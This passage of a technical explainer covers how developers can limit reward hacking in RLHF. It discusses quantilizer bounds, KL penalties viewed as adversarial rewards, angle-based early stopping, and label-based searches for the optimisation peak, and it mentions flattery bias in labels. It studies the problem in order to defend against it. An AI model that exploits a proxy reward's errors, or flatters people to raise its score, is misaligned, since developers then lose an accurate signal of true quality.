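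In Gillen's full version, the reward model gives a range of likely values for each option, and the best policy has the highest average reward under the least favourable reward function that the bound allows. A developer could estimate the bound from examples held back from training. Theoretical bounds for neural networks tend to be loose, so Gillen's simulations assumed a bound more than ten times the actual error. In the table, overstating k tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, raises q from 2.6% to 18% and more than halves the guarantee.

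Understating k is easier than overstating it, and more dangerous. If a reward model overrates one text in 500 by 5 points, that error alone adds 0.01 to k, but a random sample of 300 texts has a 55% chance of including none of the overrated ones. The calculation also requires true rewards as numbers, which comparisons do not provide.

### Which errors does a setting guard against?

One reader replied to Gillen that almost any way of restraining a policy is optimal for some worst-case problem. A developer who shows that a rule is optimal therefore also has to ask whether the worst case for which it is optimal resembles the errors of the actual reward model.

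Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, showed that restraining a policy in reinforcement learning is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who alters the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which alterations a KL penalty guards against. Let r be the proxy reward and r′ a possible true reward. If the average of exp((r − r′)/β) over the reference policy's texts is at most 1, then for any policy

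average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − β × KL divergence

The right-hand side is the KL-regularised objective, so training with the penalty raises a guaranteed minimum. Under the least favourable reward of this kind, a text that training has made m times as likely is overrated by β × log m. With β = 0.1, that is 0.46 points for a text made 100 times as likely.

Other forms of restraint make different assumptions about how rare large errors are. The last column of the table shows how much rarer a 2-point overrating must be than a 1-point one to count equally against the guarantee.

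| Restraint | What must be small, on average over the reference policy's texts | How much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The overrating | 2 times |
| χ² penalty | The square of the overrating | 4 times |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | The exponential of 10 times the overrating | 22,000 times |

A KL penalty therefore suits a reward model whose large errors are extraordinarily rare. When errors are heavy-tailed, the exponential average is infinite and the guarantee gives no bound, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' proof. The second row also covers the pessimistic sampler of Huang and colleagues. Yu and colleagues point out that the proof of this sampler's optimality assumes a small average squared error on the reference policy's answers.

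A developer can justify a method other than the quantilizer only by knowing the tail of the error distribution as well as its average, and the tail is the hardest part to measure.

### Stopping when the angle becomes too large

A second way to set the level uses geometry. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats a policy as a point in space. For a single prompt, the coordinates are the probabilities of the possible answers. Each reward function is a direction in that space, and the angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree.

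Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, with proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 3 and 2. If we subtract each reward's average, which doesn't change how policies rank, the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors is 38°. Training starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
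|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A reaches zero | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first, training moves in the proxy's direction, which improves any true reward less than 90° away. Training has to turn when the probability of A reaches zero, because probabilities can't be negative. The only way to raise the proxy further is then to move from B towards C, a direction 71° from the proxy's. In the worst case, the true reward lies 38° from the proxy on the side opposite this new direction. Training then lowers the true reward, because the angle between them is 109°, which is more than 90°.

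Training should therefore stop once α + θ exceeds 90°, where α is the angle between the direction of training and the proxy, and θ is the largest angle the developer believes there could be between the proxy and the true reward. In the example, this rule stops training at the second row, before the true reward falls from 2.40 to 2.00. But if the proxy had been exactly right, stopping there would have given a true reward of 2.60 instead of 3.00. α can only grow as training goes on, so the danger increases.

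Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of problem and proxy, using small artificial problems such as crossing a grid or avoiding a cliff. Optimising the proxy fully made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of the combinations. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but the researchers had constructed both rewards, so they knew the angle between them.

The average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10% on randomly generated problems to 44% on the cliff problem. In four cases out of five, stopping early was unnecessary because the true reward would never have fallen. Where it would have fallen, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early gave a higher true reward on average only if the fall exceeded about a fifth of the full range of reward. The line explained only 23% of the variation. The researchers recommend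 the method only where avoiding a decline is essential.

They also describe a less wasteful way to use the rule. When training reaches the stopping point, the developer could collect more information about the true reward, which narrows the angle, and then continue training. They proved that this procedure reaches the best policy if the information keeps improving. It resembles retraining the reward model between rounds, except that the angle determines when each new round starts.

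The angle is a problem for language models because it gives every possible answer equal weight, and nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. A reward model could score ordinary text perfectly and still be at a wide angle to the true reward because of its errors on strings that no policy would produce.

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by using the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's texts. This correlation is also the cosine of an angle, but it weights each text by how often the reference policy writes it. Their theory suggests subtracting λ × √χ² from the proxy reward, where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.8, λ is 0.6 standard deviations. But in their RLHF experiment they tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, so the result shows that some strength works,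 not that the formula finds it.

### Finding the peak with labels

The third approach is to measure true quality at several settings and use the best one. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm does this for sampling, and Moskovitz and colleagues did it during training to find their target scores.

The number of labels needed depends on how flat the curve is. In the earlier example, which used Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at 6.25 nats, 1.25 standard deviations above the starting point. Suppose a labeller's ratings vary for two independent reasons, differences between texts and the labeller's own noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many ratings are needed at each of two settings for the difference in quality between them to be twice its standard error.

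| Settings compared | Difference in quality | Ratings at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| Peak and a quarter of its KL divergence | 0.31 | 160 |
| Peak and half its KL divergence | 0.11 | 1,400 |
| Peak and double its KL divergence | 0.21 | 350 |

Comparing five settings to the finer standard would take about 7,000 ratings, which a large developer could afford and which is far fewer than the number of labels Stiennon and colleagues collected. Most developers need less precision, because stopping at half the peak's KL divergence loses only 9% of the gain. A few hundred ratings per setting should be enough to avoid a serious mistake, as long as quality falls as gently as the formula implies.

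With best-of-n, a developer can label one set of answers and reweight it to estimate quality for every n, but the estimate becomes less precise as n grows. At n = 100, nearly all the weight is on the few highest-scoring answers, so labelling a random sample gives only as much precision as direct ratings of 2% as many answers. Matching the precision of 1,400 direct ratings would take about 70,000 labels, so it is better to label mainly high-scoring answers. In reinforcement learning, each setting produces different text and needs its own labels.

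The best number of draws also varies. Gui and colleagues found that performance peaked at two draws for short programs, while with Gao and colleagues' larger proxies it held up through thousands. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 draws when the preference labels had 25% noise, about as much as in real data.

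The best number of draws can also differ between prompts given to the same model. If α is 1 for all prompts, but β is 0.2 for half of them and 0.4 for the rest, the best number is about 1,400 for the first group and 12 for the second. The best single setting for both is about 43 draws, which achieves 89% of the gain from separate settings. If β is 0.15 for one group and 0.45 for the other, the best single setting achieves only 75%. A developer could tune each kind of prompt separately, but would need a new set of labels for each kind, and again whenever the reward model or the policy changed.

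A developer who stops searching at the first decline in expected true reward could also miss a better setting further on, because the expected true reward can rise and fall more than once as the reward model's score increases. This happens in an example that the AI Safety Camp team calls Goodhart's rollercoaster, where the reward model's errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, as they might if several distinct faults each shifted the score by a fixed amount.

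### Has any of this worked without the true reward?

No published experiment appears to show any of these methods choosing the right level for a current large language model without access to the true reward. Gillen's simulations used artificial reward distributions, Karwowski and colleagues' problems had at most a few hundred states, and Brekelmans and colleagues tested their analysis in a small grid world. Laidlaw and colleagues did use language models, as did Khalaf and colleagues, but both groups chose the best settings with a second reward model that stood in for the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues used automatic measures of wording and variety instead.

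The theoretical rules require less information than a full search for the peak. Gillen's rule requires the average error, Karwowski and colleagues' rule the largest plausible angle, and Laidlaw and colleagues' formula the correlation. Developers can estimate all three quantities by comparing scores with true quality on a sample of ordinary texts, which they can label before any optimisation. However, the resulting setting guards against the worst arrangement of errors and is usually far too cautious.

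Some warning signs need no new labels, such as a widening gap between the scores of two preference models trained on separate halves of the data. Because a KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead proposes steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy would lower the score a lot. Under certain assumptions, the reward model is less accurate at such peaks. The developer still has to decide how strongly to steer and when to stop.

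When a program can check the answers, a developer can easily measure true quality and find the reward at which it peaks. But a developer with such a program can usually train against it directly, and so has less need of a learned reward model. For essays, advice and conversation, the labels come from people or other language models. If those labels share a bias toward flattery with the reward model, the measured peak will be at a higher reward than the true one.
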